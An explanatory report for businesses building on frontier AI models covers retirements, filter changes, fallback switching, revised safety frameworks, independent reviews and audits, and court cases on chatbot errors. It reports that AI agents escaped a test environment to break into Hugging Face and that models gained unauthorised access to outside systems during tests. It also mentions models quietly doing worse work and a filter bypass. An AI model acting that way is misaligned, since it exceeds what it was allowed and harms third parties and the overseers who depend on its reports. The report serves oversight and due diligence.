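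## What happens when the developer changes the model or its safety policy after launch?

A business that has read the system card and tested its product knows how the model behaved at the time of testing. Afterwards the developer may release a new version, withdraw the old one, add a filter or rewrite its safety framework. Some of these changes affect the product even when the business hasn't changed its own software. Developers' firmest promises of advance notice cover only the retirement of models.

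### New versions and retirements

Software that uses a model through an API names the model in every request. Some names always lead to the latest version. Google Cloud's "auto-updated" names, for instance, switch to each new stable model as it comes out. A business can avoid automatic switches by naming a specific version, but on Google's Gemini API even that doesn't guarantee the business will keep the model it tested.

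Google released Gemini 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, then withdrew it eight weeks later, on 8 October, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash. Google announced the change in its release notes that day. The notes contain no earlier warning, though Google may have told customers in other ways. On 18 September, Google had also assured existing users of Gemini 2.5 Pro that the model would stay available "until further notice". It gave that notice on 2 November and began sending requests for the model to Gemini 3.8 Flash on 1 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, which copies Google's announcements.

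Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and a similar OpenAI page set minimum notice periods before retiring a model. Google's release notes give dates for individual models but no minimum notice period.

| Developer | Minimum notice of retirement | Recent case | Requests after retirement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 60 days | Claude Sonnet 4.5: 61 days | Fail |
| OpenAI | 6 months for generally available models, 3 months for specialised variants, as little as 2 weeks for previews | GPT-4.1: 3 months | Fail |
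| Google (Gemini API) | None in the release notes | Gemini 4 Argon: 14 days | Often go to another model |

Sending requests to another model keeps a product running, which suits a recipe app. Returning an error is probably safer for the pharmacy's assistant, because staff notice when it stops working but may not notice that an untested model has started answering questions about medicines. In its notice about Argon, Google warns that the replacement, Gemini 4 Carbon, can cost more and respond more slowly on complex tasks. Google doesn't mention refusals or accuracy there, and two weeks is a short time to test for them.

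An earlier version of Anthropic's *Model Deprecations*, from around autumn 2024, promised longer notice, at least six months for all but the company's oldest models. Anthropic still expects to keep each new model for at least a year after release. It emails customers who use a retiring model through its own API, but advises those on cloud platforms to check the dates themselves. Amazon Bedrock and Google's Claude service set their own retirement dates.

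OpenAI seems to have given less than its own minimum notice when it announced on 14 October 2026 that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Its policy allows shorter notice for safety or compliance reasons, but its page doesn't cite such a reason. A user on OpenAI's forum complained that the shutdown came "without required notice".

OpenAI recommends GPT-6 Luna as the replacement for GPT-4.1, so a business that spent hours rewriting its prompt for GPT-4.1 may have to do it again. Versions that customers fine-tuned will shut down on the same day. From 6 January, customers can't start new fine-tuning jobs in OpenAI's self-service system, a change OpenAI announced eight months ahead. A firm that relies on a fine-tuned GPT-4.1 therefore has to train a replacement before then, find another supplier or manage with prompts alone.

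### New filters under the same name

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with new filters that flagged requests about cybersecurity, most requests about biology and chemistry, and attempts to copy the model's abilities into a rival. Claude Opus 4.8, a less capable model, answered the flagged requests instead. Anthropic reported that this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions.

Three days later, the US government learned of a way around the model's filters and ordered Anthropic to cut off all foreign nationals. The order arrived at 5:21pm, and Anthropic disabled Fable 5 for every customer that day, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*. Anthropic later explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that it had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. A promise of 60 days' notice does not protect customers from such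 an order. ServeTheHome's *Anthropic Halts Access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5* gives a first-hand account of a software project that stopped midway, and reports that the older Opus models were much less accurate on it.

Fable 5 returned on 1 July with a new filter, which Anthropic had announced the day before. The filter blocked the reported technique in more than 99% of cases, but Anthropic acknowledges that it also flagged harmless coding and debugging requests more often. A software company that tested the model in June would therefore have seen more refusals in July, even though the model's name had not changed.

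Anthropic changed the filters again on 6 August, when it updated the biology filter on its own platforms, with the update to reach cloud hosts later. For a while, customers of different hosts could get different answers from the same model. Anthropic's help page on these filters includes no promise of advance notice of changes, and OpenAI's notice periods apply only to retirements.

### When a second model answers

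Claude's own apps switch to another model automatically and label the reply with the name of the model that wrote it. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation* explains that API customers have to set up the switch themselves. Until they do, a flagged request returns a response that their software treats as successful, with a refusal code and often no text. A firm that had read only the launch announcement might expect Opus to answer instead, and its customers might see a blank reply.

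Suppose the pharmacy's software firm tests Fable 5 thoroughly, then turns on automatic switching. If the assistant has 10,000 conversations a month and 5% trigger a filter, Opus will answer in about 500. The true share could be higher or lower, since Anthropic's figure is an average across all kinds of use. The filters cover toxicology and drug design, so questions about overdoses or poisons may be among those most likely to trigger them. Opus, which the firm hasn't tested, would then answer some of the questions where a mistake does the most harm.

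"Weaker" here refers to ability. Anthropic found similarly low levels of misaligned behaviour in Opus 4.8 and in Mythos 5, which has the same underlying model as Fable 5. Opus may handle the pharmacy's questions well, but the firm wrote and tested its system prompt for a different model. It can't know whether the prompt works as well on Opus without testing it.

Some features described in Anthropic's *Refusals and fallback* make the switch harder to test:

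- The filters check everything the model reads, so a leaflet about poisons could trigger a switch after an innocent question.
- If a filter stops Fable partway through a streamed reply, the second model can continue from the text already on the screen.
- After a switch, later messages in the conversation usually go straight to the second model for about an hour.
- Anthropic doesn't publish its default choice of second model for each case, and the choice can change. It now recommends Opus 5 for biology and Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity.

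Before the June suspension, even professional testers couldn't readily tell which model had answered, according to *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. API responses now name the model, so the firm can record it for every conversation. The firm can also choose the second model itself, as Anthropic suggests for customers who want one they have "qualified", and run its full set of tests on both models. Or it can leave model switching turned off and show "please ask the pharmacist" whenever Fable refuses.

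The firm should run these tests through the host it will use in production. *Fallbacks*, part of the manual for a testing tool from the UK's AI Security Institute, warns that the tool's automatic switching works only on Anthropic's own API and has no effect on the Amazon, Google and Microsoft clouds.

Fable 5 also came with a new rule that Anthropic keeps all traffic, including traffic through cloud hosts, for 30 days to help it detect attacks. *Introducing Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* rules out exceptions for customers with a zero-retention arrangement. A pharmacy that had promised its customers that no AI supplier would store their messages couldn't upgrade without breaking or changing that promise.

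### A rewritten safety framework

The first version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy set levels of dangerous capability and the safeguards each one required. According to GovAI, Anthropic committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put those safeguards in place in time. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes Anthropic as saying the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if safety measures fall behind.

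Version 3.0 dropped that unilateral commitment on 24 February 2026. Anthropic now lists its own plans separately from "Our Recommendations for Industry-Wide Safety". Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an executive said it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead".

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy took effect on the day the company announced it. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many people who follow the company closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some now consider all such commitments worthless. A voluntary policy can still accurately describe a developer's current safeguards, so it isn't worthless to a business customer, but it is weak evidence of what the safeguards will be next year.

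Customers get better notice of changes to the usage policy than of changes to the safety framework. In its *Usage policy update* (2025), Anthropic announced a change on 15 August 2025, a month before it took effect. Anthropic also offers to email customers when it updates its usage policy or commercial terms. The safety framework isn't listed among the documents those emails cover, so customers have to check its web page, where Anthropic posts each version with its date.

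Suppose the software firm's risk file from 2025 includes the risk that Anthropic will release a model before its safeguards are ready. As the control, it cites Anthropic's commitment to pause. That control no longer exists, so the firm would have to:

- cite the version now in force, and describe it as Anthropic's stated plans
- reassess the risk without the pause
- add a control of its own, such as testing each new model before using it
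- correct the claim wherever it has repeated it, for example in a client's security questionnaire
- keep the old entry and its date, as a record of what the firm relied on at the time

The pharmacy assistant's risk rating might hardly change, because the pause was about catastrophic risks. A firm that sells tools for biology research would have more to reconsider. Both firms would also have to keep checking the safety policy, since Anthropic published versions 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 by the end of May.

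### Problems discovered after launch

Sometimes a developer learns something new about a model that hasn't changed. For example, months after launch, it might discover that the model does worse work on one kind of task, with no indication to the user. A business would struggle to notice this itself, because the work would look finished.

A software firm, for example, might have asked the model to write attacks for testing the firm's chatbot. If the attacks were weak, the firm could have concluded that its chatbot was safe. Now that the developer has reported the problem, the firm should repeat the test with another model or have a person check the attacks. It can do this only if it hears about the report and has kept a record of which model wrote the attacks.

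When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, businesses found out late. The agents escaped their test environment sometime between 11 and 13 July, according to ITPro's *Hugging Face CEO calls for ‘radical transparency’ in wake of OpenAI attack*. Businesses learned about the attack in stages, first from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) and then from OpenAI (2026).

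| Date | Published by | What a business could learn |
|---|---|---|
| 16 July | Hugging Face | An AI agent had got into some internal datasets and credentials. The company was still checking whether this affected customers' data and would contact those concerned. |
| 21 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's models were responsible. They included GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model, both running in a test without the usual filters. |
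| 28 July | OpenAI | The unreleased model was a research prototype never meant for sale. During the attack, the models had also used four accounts on four other services. |
| 29 July | OpenAI | Outside groups, including METR, were reviewing the incident, and a technical report would follow. |

OpenAI wrote its notice for security teams and promised to contact the owners of affected services. The notice has no section for businesses that build on its models. OpenAI may have contacted some of these businesses privately, but going by its public statements, they found out on 21 July with everyone else, at least eight days after the agents got out.

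It's unclear how early OpenAI could have told them. OpenAI says its security team discovered the unusual activity internally, while ITPro cites a Reuters report that the company didn't know what had happened until after Hugging Face had contained the attack. Both could be true if OpenAI noticed something odd without connecting it to Hugging Face. On 24 July OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said the company was still investigating, according to Fortune's *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details* (2026).

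The two companies' announcements came five days apart, which is fairly quick for an incident of this kind, and publishing technical details before anyone had fixed the flaws could have helped other attackers. A pharmacy whose assistant could only look up stock had little to do while it waited. But a company that let GPT-5.6 Sol run code on machines that held passwords needed to know straight away that the model could break out of a restricted network. OpenAI could have briefly warned those customers on 21 July and advised them which permissions to check.

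### Yearly reviews are too slow

Many companies review their suppliers once a year. If a business reviewed Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 1 December 2025 and planned its next review for 1 December 2026, Anthropic would have retired the model the day before the second review.

According to the dates on its retirement page, Anthropic released 12 generally available models and retired eight between January and early December 2026. That is about one change every 17 days, not counting changes to filters. Anthropic also published four versions of its safety framework between February and May, and a new usage policy took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, which tracks such documents. OpenAI released eight models between 29 September and 19 November, according to endoflife.date, which tracks software versions.

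Most of these changes don't affect a given product, and repeating the whole review after each one would take up most of a business's time. A yearly review still works for subjects that change slowly, such as a supplier's finances. The business can check the model itself when the developer announces a model's retirement or reports a new problem, or when an unfamiliar model name appears in the logs.

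The developer may change filters without any such signal, so the business also needs to repeat a small test on a schedule. The pharmacy's software firm could send the assistant the same 300 questions every week. If the failure rate rose from 1% to 5%, the firm would see about 15 failures instead of three. Each run would cost about $21 at Fable 5's launch prices, assuming 2,000 tokens in and 1,000 out per question, and a pharmacist would need to check any answers that had changed.

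Anthropic's emails go to the software firm that holds the account, so the pharmacy doesn't receive them directly. The pharmacy can ask the firm to warn it before the assistant changes models, and its staff can test the assistant each month with a dozen questions of their own.

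## Can a business check whether a developer's safety claims are true?

A business can check some claims itself, but many important ones are about the developer's internal practices. Suppose the pharmacy's software firm reads that a model gave no harmful help in 94.67% of tests, that the developer monitors traffic for misuse, and that it will hold back any model whose risks are "unacceptable". The firm can test the model's answers, but only someone with access to the developer's systems can check the monitoring. Nobody can check the promise to hold back models until the developer defines "unacceptable".

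For each claim, the firm can ask whether it is specific enough to check, whether anyone independent has checked it, and whether the firm can see what they found.

### Is the claim specific enough to check?

The 94.67% is the API result from the Fable 5.1 card. If the firm sent the model 500 similar requests, it should see about 27 failures, though chance could produce from about 17 to 36. If it saw 60, the published figure might be wrong, but the firm's requests might also be harder or its grading stricter. To tell which, the firm would need Anthropic's prompts and grading rules.

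*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) found that developers often publish too little about their tests for outsiders to repeat them. The index scores 13 companies out of 100 on how much they disclose about building, testing and distributing their main model. Seven of the companies prepared their own reports for it, and the researchers gathered the information on the other six, including Anthropic.

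| Group | Companies | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Top | IBM, Writer, AI21 Labs | 78 |
| Middle | Anthropic, Google, Amazon, OpenAI, DeepSeek, Meta, Alibaba | 36 |
| Bottom | Mistral, Midjourney, xAI | 15 |

IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Companies disclosed least about their training data, the computing power they used in training, and how people use the models after release. Most published many test results, but no company adequately disclosed how far its training data overlapped with the tests. A model trained on the test questions can score well from memory, so a buyer can't tell how well a high-scoring model will do on new questions.

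The average fell from 58 in 2024 to just under 41 in 2025. Part of the fall may come from new indicators and the addition of less open companies, but some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs, for example, stopped publishing its training compute and energy use, although its overall score was still among the highest.

A company can score high by disclosing a lot even if its model is unsafe, and some of the information, such as energy use, is of little value to a pharmacy. The three top companies all sell mainly to other businesses, which may mean that developers disclose more when businesses are their main customers, though the sample is small.

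Promises about future conduct are even harder to check than test results. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scores the frameworks of 12 companies against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria cover how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and how it governs the process. These four areas count equally. One criterion is whether the company states the maximum risk it will accept, perhaps as a number of deaths or a sum of money. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

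The median score was 18%. Anthropic scored highest with 34%, followed by OpenAI with 33%, and Cohere scored lowest with 8%. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, often because companies used words such as "severe" without giving measurable conditions. Stelling and colleagues conclude that outsiders would struggle to tell whether a company had kept its commitments.

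Aviation is a demanding standard for such a young industry, so Stelling and colleagues also calculated what a company would score if it copied the best practice any of the 12 had adopted on each criterion. Such a company would score 54%, three times the median score. (One of their tables gives 51%, because it lists a lower best score for risk analysis.) The gap was widest in governance, where a company could reach 75% by copying its peers but the median was 20%. Seven of the 12 frameworks scored zero on internal audit, which a company can set up without a scientific breakthrough.

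These scores rate companies' written frameworks and don't measure whether companies follow them. xAI committed to sharing evaluation results but released Grok 4 without a model card. But a careful company with a short framework would score badly. Stelling and her co-authors worked at SaferAI, which had helped the Emirati company G42 write the framework that came third. They scored Anthropic's policy before its 2026 rewrite, so the 34% doesn't apply to the current version.

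According to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), frameworks have become more complete since then, but they sometimes still lack numerical thresholds, independent audits and clear rules about who makes decisions.

### Has anyone independent checked it?

METR has reviewed parts of both risk reports that Anthropic published in 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, examined the August report's argument that catastrophic risk from misaligned models was low. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the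 risk if it were higher.

A risk described as "low" is less reassuring than it sounds if it is low because the model's abilities are limited. The risk could then rise with the next model, even if every safeguard stays the same.

The review also had limits. Jurkovic and colleagues relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. The Frontier Model Forum warns that such reviews show how a developer intended its safeguards to work, not necessarily how they work in practice. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but did neither, and METR made only minor changes after hearing Anthropic's comments.

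In May, METR (2026) had reached a similar verdict on the February report's section about AI that automates research. METR agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low, but it relied on evidence from outside the report, including its own tests, and would probably have disagreed on the report's evidence alone. It criticised the small sample and coarse questions of an internal survey that Anthropic had cited about how its models were used. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". A business that heard only that METR agreed with Anthropic would not know about these problems with the report's evidence.

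Preparing for an outside review can also turn up problems. In July 2026, Anthropic reported that it had searched roughly 141,000 transcripts and found three incidents in which its models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems during tests. In August, while assembling transcripts for METR, its staff found a fourth incident in transcripts that the search had missed. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other incidents as serious, according to its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026).

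Nothing suggests Anthropic was hiding the fourth incident. It also took eleven months to notice the lapse in its bioweapon filters, which led it to revise an earlier risk rating for the worse, according to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026). An honest developer can publish a false claim, so even a buyer who trusts the developer's good faith needs someone to check the facts.

In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that it isn't, because METR has too few staff, is too close to Anthropic and has no authority that Anthropic can't revoke. Gyges quotes METR's disclosure that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. An accountant with such ties to a client might have to withdraw from the audit.

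METR has nevertheless published findings that embarrass Anthropic. It received free use of the models but no payment for its largest assessment of the company, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Gyges's point about authority is harder to answer, because METR can't make Anthropic fix a problem.

METR's reviews also concern catastrophic risk, so they don't cover everyday errors such as a wrong dose.

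### What a reader of the public version misses

The public version of the August report stated that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the central estimate in the private version was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but said the true figure could plausibly exceed two. METR calculated a figure of 1.97 from one indicator in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more than "less than two".

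The public sentence matched Anthropic's best guess, but a reader could easily have assumed a comfortable margin. METR, which had read the private version, agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

In the October review, Anthropic had also left examples out of the public report, and these led Jurkovic and colleagues to think that its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. In both cases, the public version made the developer look better than the full evidence did. Two cases can't establish that redactions usually have this effect, but a reader shouldn't assume that they are neutral.

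Sometimes redaction removes most of the key evidence from a public assessment. For its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff inside Anthropic for eleven weeks to conduct about fifteen interviews and study internal data. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before. But METR reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers move faster. METR adds that much of it had several plausible interpretations. Public readers can't weigh these themselves, so they have to trust METR's judgment.

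METR had the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether its findings depended on them. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers a pilot assessment of Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, includes a similar statement that, except where noted, the companies redacted nothing important to the conclusions. Such a statement reveals nothing confidential, and it lets a buyer know whether the public version is a fair guide to the full one.

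### What an audit could tell a buyer

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026) proposes deeper and more regular outside checks. Auditors would verify a developer's claims using non-public information, such as training records, staff interviews and the model's internals. They would also compare the developer's practices with its own policies, the law and industry best practice.

The proposed audits would cover more than the safety frameworks do. They would address harm from a model's ordinary errors, such as false medical information, as well as misuse, data theft and social harms such as encouraging self-harm. The audits would therefore cover the pharmacy's worries, although the auditors would examine the developer and not the pharmacy's assistant.

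Because some audits dig deeper than others, the proposal defines four AI Assurance Levels (AALs).

| Level | What the auditors can do | Status in January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Assess a particular system, relying heavily on information from the developer | The best of existing practice, and the recommended minimum for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | See more non-public information, rely less on the developer's statements and assess the company more broadly | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
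| AAL-3 | Take fewer things for granted and assess the full range of systems, processes and risks | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Rule out significant deception by the developer | Not yet feasible |

Even with the recommended minimum access, auditors would still have to rely on much of what the developer tells them, so a buyer who sees "independently audited" should ask how much the auditors could see. Jurkovic and colleagues had only a report written by Anthropic, which probably put them near the low end of access. METR spent eleven weeks inside the company and could see much more.

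Customers would normally see only a summary or a redacted version of the audit report. The full report would go to the developer's board and executives, and in some cases to regulators. But each report would have a standard structure and include its scope, level of assurance and reasoning, so a software firm could at least compare two developers.

Each finding would also come with the conditions under which it held, and would no longer apply once they changed. Models and filters change often, and this would let a firm know that an audit from June didn't cover a filter added in July.

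Some of the proposal's contributors work for organisations that could gain from it, including METR, Apollo Research, the testing company UL Solutions and the AI Underwriting Company. Auditors would also have a reason to please developers if developers paid them. Brundage and colleagues acknowledge this and call for urgent work on other ways to pay auditors. They also want a non-profit body to supervise auditors, working to government-approved standards. Until a body like that exists, audits could become a box-ticking exercise, which they list among their concerns.

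### An error rate that hospitals couldn't check

Pieces Technologies, a health software company in Dallas, sold hospitals a generative AI product that summarised patients' conditions and treatment for staff. The company advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of less than one per 100,000. At least four large Texas hospitals were using the product when the state's attorney general investigated. He alleged that the figure was probably inaccurate and might have misled the hospitals, and announced a settlement in September 2024. Pieces denied wrongdoing and paid no penalty, and the settlement didn't establish the true rate.

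Pieces didn't train frontier models, but its customers had the same problem as a business reading a system card. They couldn't interpret the seemingly precise figure without knowing what Pieces counted as "severe" and how it looked for errors. A nurse might consider it a severe error if a summary left out an allergy, but the omission might not count as a hallucination because the software hadn't invented anything.

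Even with a clear definition, a hospital would have had great difficulty checking the rate. If reviewers find no severe errors in a random sample, the true rate could still be as high as about three divided by the sample size, at the usual 95% confidence level. Finding none in 1,000 summaries is consistent with a rate of up to 0.3%, or 300 times what Pieces advertised. To confirm the advertised rate, a hospital would have to review about 300,000 summaries without finding a single severe error. At two minutes each, that would take 10,000 hours, or about five years of full-time work for one person.

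The settlement required Pieces either to disclose what any such measure meant and how the company had calculated it, or to have an independent auditor substantiate its claims. With the definition and method, a hospital could check in an afternoon, instead of five years, whether Pieces had reviewed enough summaries to support the number. The hospital would still need an auditor to tell whether Pieces had graded the summaries honestly.

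### Why developers limit access

The Frontier Model Forum, which represents the developers, supports outside assessments "where appropriate" and gives several reasons for limiting them. Detailed documents about safeguards could help people get around them. Repeating a test takes a lot of time and computing power, and may require the exact prompts, the scoring rules and a nearly identical version of the model, some of which a developer may regard as trade secrets. Frontier models can also give different answers to the same question. Few organisations are qualified to do the work, and they have no common technical standards.

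The security argument for redaction is strong for bioweapons filters, because a list of questions that get past them would help an attacker far more than it would help the pharmacy. The trade-secret argument is harder to judge, because information that could speed up a rival may also embarrass the developer, and an outsider can't tell which reason led to a redaction.

Both arguments are better reasons for restricting publication than for keeping auditors out. Brundage and colleagues point out that companies already show confidential material to financial auditors, possible buyers and security testers under strict terms. METR saw the evidence that Anthropic redacted, and Anthropic still kept it from its competitors.

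Assessors are scarce, and METR's largest assessment took about half a person-year to cover one question at one developer. Thousands of downstream businesses couldn't each send a team, and no developer could host them all. This is a reason for all of a developer's customers to share one good audit, as investors share the audit of a company's accounts.

These arguments do little to justify secrecy about ordinary errors. A developer that disclosed how it tested a model's answers about common medicines would give little help to an attacker or a rival. It does have one good reason to keep some of the questions private, since published questions can end up in training data and spoil the test. But it could publish a sample of the questions with the grading rules and let an auditor run the rest.

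## If someone is harmed, can the business point to the developer's safety documents?

A business can show a court the developer's safety documents, but they probably won't excuse it. They may help prove that the business chose the model carefully, or they may prove that it knew about the weakness that hurt someone.

Suppose the pharmacy's AI assistant tells a customer that two medicines are safe together, and the customer takes them and ends up in hospital. The customer sues the pharmacy and the software firm. Both reply that they picked a leading model with a system card of more than 200 pages.

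### What the customer has to prove

In the US, Canada or Britain, the customer would probably sue for negligence, which means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Courts compare what the business did with what a sensible business would have done in its position.

| What the customer must prove | In this case | How the system card could matter |
|---|---|---|
| The business owed them a duty of care | It gave health information to a customer | Hardly at all |
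| It didn't take reasonable care | It never tested questions about drug combinations | As evidence of a careful choice, or of a warning it ignored |
| That failure caused the harm | Testing would have revealed the error | If the card had no results on medicines, reading it wouldn't have prevented the injury |
| They suffered a loss | Hospital bills and lost wages | Not at all |

The third row can help a business that never opened the card, because the customer would then have to rely on some other failure, such as the lack of testing.

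On the second row, the system card supports only part of a defence. *Liability for AI* (Eckert, 2026) describes the Swiss approach, under which a company must select its AI tool carefully, organise its use appropriately and monitor its output. A system card is evidence about selection, but it can't show that the firm wrote a sound system prompt or that anyone at the pharmacy was watching for mistakes.

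### Why following common practice isn't enough

The business might add that everyone in its industry relies on the developer's tests. US courts considered a similar argument in the T. J. Hooper case. In 1928, two coal barges sank in a storm off New Jersey while tugs, one of them the T. J. Hooper, were towing them. The tugs had no working radio receivers, so their captains missed weather reports that would have led them to seek shelter.

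According to *Catastrophic Liability* (Kierans, Rittichier and colleagues, 2025), tugs commonly went without radio receivers, but in 1932 the court still ruled against the tugs. A receiver cost little compared with the cargo it could save. The judge, Learned Hand, wrote that a whole trade "may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

Hand later turned this comparison into a formula, which US courts treat as a guide more than a calculation. A business is careless if it skips a precaution for which

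B < P × L

where B is the cost of the precaution, P is how much it reduces the probability of harm, and L is the size of the loss.

The software firm's weekly test of 300 questions would cost about $1,100 a year in API fees. Suppose a pharmacist's time brings the total to $5,000. If the test cuts the yearly chance of a $1 million injury by one percentage point, it prevents $10,000 of expected harm a year, and skipping it looks careless. If it cuts the chance by only 0.1 points, it prevents $1,000 a year, and the firm could reasonably spend the money on something else.

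Common practice still counts as evidence, because it suggests which precautions are practical. Only five of the 16 people Gao and colleagues interviewed had looked up a model's risks, so a business may well be right that hardly anyone reads system cards, but that defence could still fail. Kierans and colleagues argue that voluntary standards can carry legal weight for the same reason. If a published framework shows that a precaution is reasonable, a company that ignored it can't defend itself by saying that its competitors ignored it too.

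Some courts give common practice more weight. In December 2025, China's Hangzhou Internet Court found an AI company not liable for false information its chatbot had generated. The company had used accuracy measures common in the industry and had warned users about mistakes, according to CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI "Hallucinations"* (2026). The company ran its own model, so it had direct evidence of its precautions. A downstream business would have to rely on the developer for much of that evidence.

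### Companies that had to answer for their AI

Companies lost three recent cases after their AI systems gave the public false information. The claimant had to prove carelessness in only one.

| Case | Who built the AI | Did the claimant have to prove carelessness? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air Canada, British Columbia, February 2024 | Unknown | Yes | C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees |
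| Aesthetify, Hamm, Germany, May 2026 | A contractor, according to the company | No | Order to stop the claims, and €260 in costs |
| Google, Munich, Germany, May 2026 | Google | No | Interim order to stop most of the claims |

Jake Moffatt asked Air Canada's chatbot about reduced fares after a grandmother's death. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could apply within 90 days of buying the ticket. The airline's policy page ruled out applications after travel, and Air Canada refused the refund.

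The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) deals with three defences:

- Air Canada argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents, including a chatbot. The tribunal replied that the chatbot was part of the airline's website, and that the airline was responsible for everything on it.
- Air Canada pointed out that the chatbot had linked to the correct policy. The tribunal saw no reason why customers should have to check one part of a website against another.
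- Air Canada relied on its contract terms but didn't produce them, so this defence failed for lack of proof.

Another company might do better on the third point if it submitted the contract. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about what kind of chatbot it used, so the case doesn't settle whether evidence of careful selection and testing would have helped. It was also a small claim, decided on written submissions.

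The Hamm case is closer to the pharmacy's position. In April 2025, a chatbot run by Aesthetify, a German cosmetic treatment company, falsely told someone that the two doctors who own the company were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The company's website had never claimed this.

Aesthetify's defences all failed, according to the judgment, which the consumer association Verbraucherzentrale NRW has published.

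| Aesthetify's defence | Why the court rejected it |
|---|---|
| The chatbot worked autonomously, so no person had decided what it would say | The company ran the chatbot, set its limits and could change its answers |
| A contractor had built the chatbot and trained it only on accurate material from the company | The company had to answer for its contractor, and the answers were still false |
| Nobody could have foreseen the false answers | Patients would obviously ask about qualifications, and it was obvious that a chatbot might invent an answer |
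| The public knows that AI makes mistakes | Many people trust a computer's answer more than a person's, and the company wouldn't have installed a chatbot that its customers distrusted |

The court based its ruling on unfair competition law and treated the chatbot's false answers as Aesthetify's own statements, so it didn't need to find carelessness. But it added that Aesthetify would also have lost under a duty-of-care test, because courts set especially strict standards for health businesses and the problem was easy to prevent. After the complaint, the company added an instruction to the chatbot's prompt and a filter that blocked the German word for a medical specialist. The court concluded that the company could have done this before launch.

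A US court might not draw that conclusion as readily, because federal rules of evidence generally bar claimants from using a later repair to prove negligence. The rest of the reasoning would still worry any business that planned to rely on a system card. Aesthetify lost even though it could show that its own source material was correct, which is better evidence than a general report on a model. However, the court did not decide what happens when a user provokes a false answer with a loaded question, and it allowed an appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice.

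The Munich case concerned AI Overviews, the summaries that Google shows above its search results. Google's search box suggested adding the German word for "scam" to a publisher's name. The resulting summary began with "Yes" and linked the publisher to subscription traps, apparently because the AI had confused it with other companies. Google argued that it was only displaying other people's information, like any search engine, and so was liable only once someone had told it about an obvious violation. The court rejected this argument (LG München I, 2026) because the summary was in Google's own words and included claims that none of the linked pages made.

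Google also argued that users could check the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court replied that the chance to check a false statement doesn't normally free the person who made it from liability. It added that the summaries would be much less useful if people had to check every link. The court also didn't accept that Google needed the special protection German courts give to search engines, because people can search the internet without AI summaries.

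In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) argues that the principle applies to any company that puts a generative system between itself and the public. The Munich ruling may not fully support a claim that broad, because it relied on Google alone being able to influence its algorithms, and a downstream business can't change the model's weights. The Hamm ruling supports Vetrugno's view better, because the control in that case came from the prompt and the filter, which most downstream businesses have.

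The law in Germany isn't settled. Google planned to appeal the Munich ruling, according to *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026). Grünecker's *AI Search Engines Before German Courts* (2026) describes that ruling and a Berlin ruling from a few days later as part of an emerging debate.

No US court appeared to have decided a similar case by mid-June 2026, according to DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026). California's AB 316 bars a company that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending itself by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The company can still present evidence about what caused the harm, whether anyone could have foreseen it, and how much others were at fault. A system card could be relevant to each of these questions.

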